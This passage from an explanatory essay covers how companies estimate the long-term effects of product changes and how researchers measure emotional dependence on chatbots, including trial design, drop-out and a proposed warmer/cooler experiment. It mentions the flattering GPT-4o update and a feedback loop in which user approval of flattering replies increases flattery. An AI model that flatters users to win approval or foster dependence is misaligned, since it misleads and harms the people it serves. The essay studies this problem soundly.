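A holdout group can also miss effects that spread between users. For example, people who are shown no ads still see posts from friends and publishers whose behavior the ads may have changed. The comparison becomes harder to interpret if the company keeps changing the main version, because the difference then reflects a series of updates rather than any single one.

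### What companies do now

According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more. Otherwise, companies usually extrapolate from short tests, and decision-makers adjust the results using their own judgement.

The simplest surrogate for a long-term effect is the short-term effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, and participants found it hard to improve on. On social media, for example, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test shows about 15% of it, so the company would multiply its result by nearly seven to estimate the final effect.

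To find that factor, a company needs some long experiments on similar changes. Participants preferred surrogates based on past experiments to those based on ordinary user records, but few platforms have enough long experiments to build the preferred kind. The long experiments they do have are also a biased selection, because teams usually stop a test early when it goes very badly, which leaves the least evidence about the most harmful changes.

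These methods predict business outcomes, such as daily use six months later. Even a perfect forecast of daily use wouldn't show a chatbot developer whether people had become dependent, because a person who can't get through the day without the chatbot counts as a success on that measure. The users who returned more often to the flattering GPT-4o update also counted as successes.

### Trials with chatbot users

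To measure dependence, researchers have to ask people about it. MIT and OpenAI did so in a four-week randomized study of ChatGPT, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They compared a text chatbot with neutral and engaging voice versions, and personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the four outcomes as loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, covers distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it.

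*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. It describes these effects as small but significant. These results don't establish that the chatbot was the cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the time people spent, and lonely people may have talked to it more.

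The study also had no group without a chatbot, so changes in the average across all participants over the four weeks could have another cause, such as the time of year. Comparing the randomized groups can show whether an engaging voice creates more dependence than text, but not how much dependence ChatGPT creates overall.

Another trial came closer to that comparison. For five weeks, 89 people used a chatbot such as Copilot, Gemini or ChatGPT in a social and emotional way for at least 10 minutes a day, while 60 others used the internet and AI as they normally would. With groups of this size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The six-month experiment on social media feeds described earlier found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. A user loop could be many times stronger than that and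 still go undetected in a trial this small.

An earlier study followed new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks and surveyed them every two weeks. That is long for this field but shorter than the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to settle.

Drop-out is a bigger problem in longer trials. Suppose ten people start, five with a dependence score of 1 and five with a score of 3, so the average is 2. If three of the low scorers get bored and leave, the average rises to about 2.4 even though nobody's score has changed. Researchers can reduce drop-out by paying people to finish. MIT and OpenAI, for example, paid $100 for completing their study. But payment may also keep people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned, so the trial no longer shows who would have left.

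A chatbot company could adapt Google's method by randomly giving new users a warmer or cooler version for three months, then giving both groups the same version and comparing how they rate flattering and candid replies. In the earlier example, people approved of flattering replies 20 percentage points more often than candid ones, and the loop strength was 0.8. If three months with the warmer version widened that gap to 22 points, the loop strength would rise to 0.88. An initial 4-point rise in flattery would then grow to 33 points instead of 20.

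A chatbot that stores facts from earlier conversations will still treat the two groups differently after the company gives them the same model. Any remaining difference between the groups then reflects both what the users learned and what the system stored. The company could separate these effects by switching memory off for a random half of each group during the final period. It would also need to survey people who had left, since they no longer give ratings.
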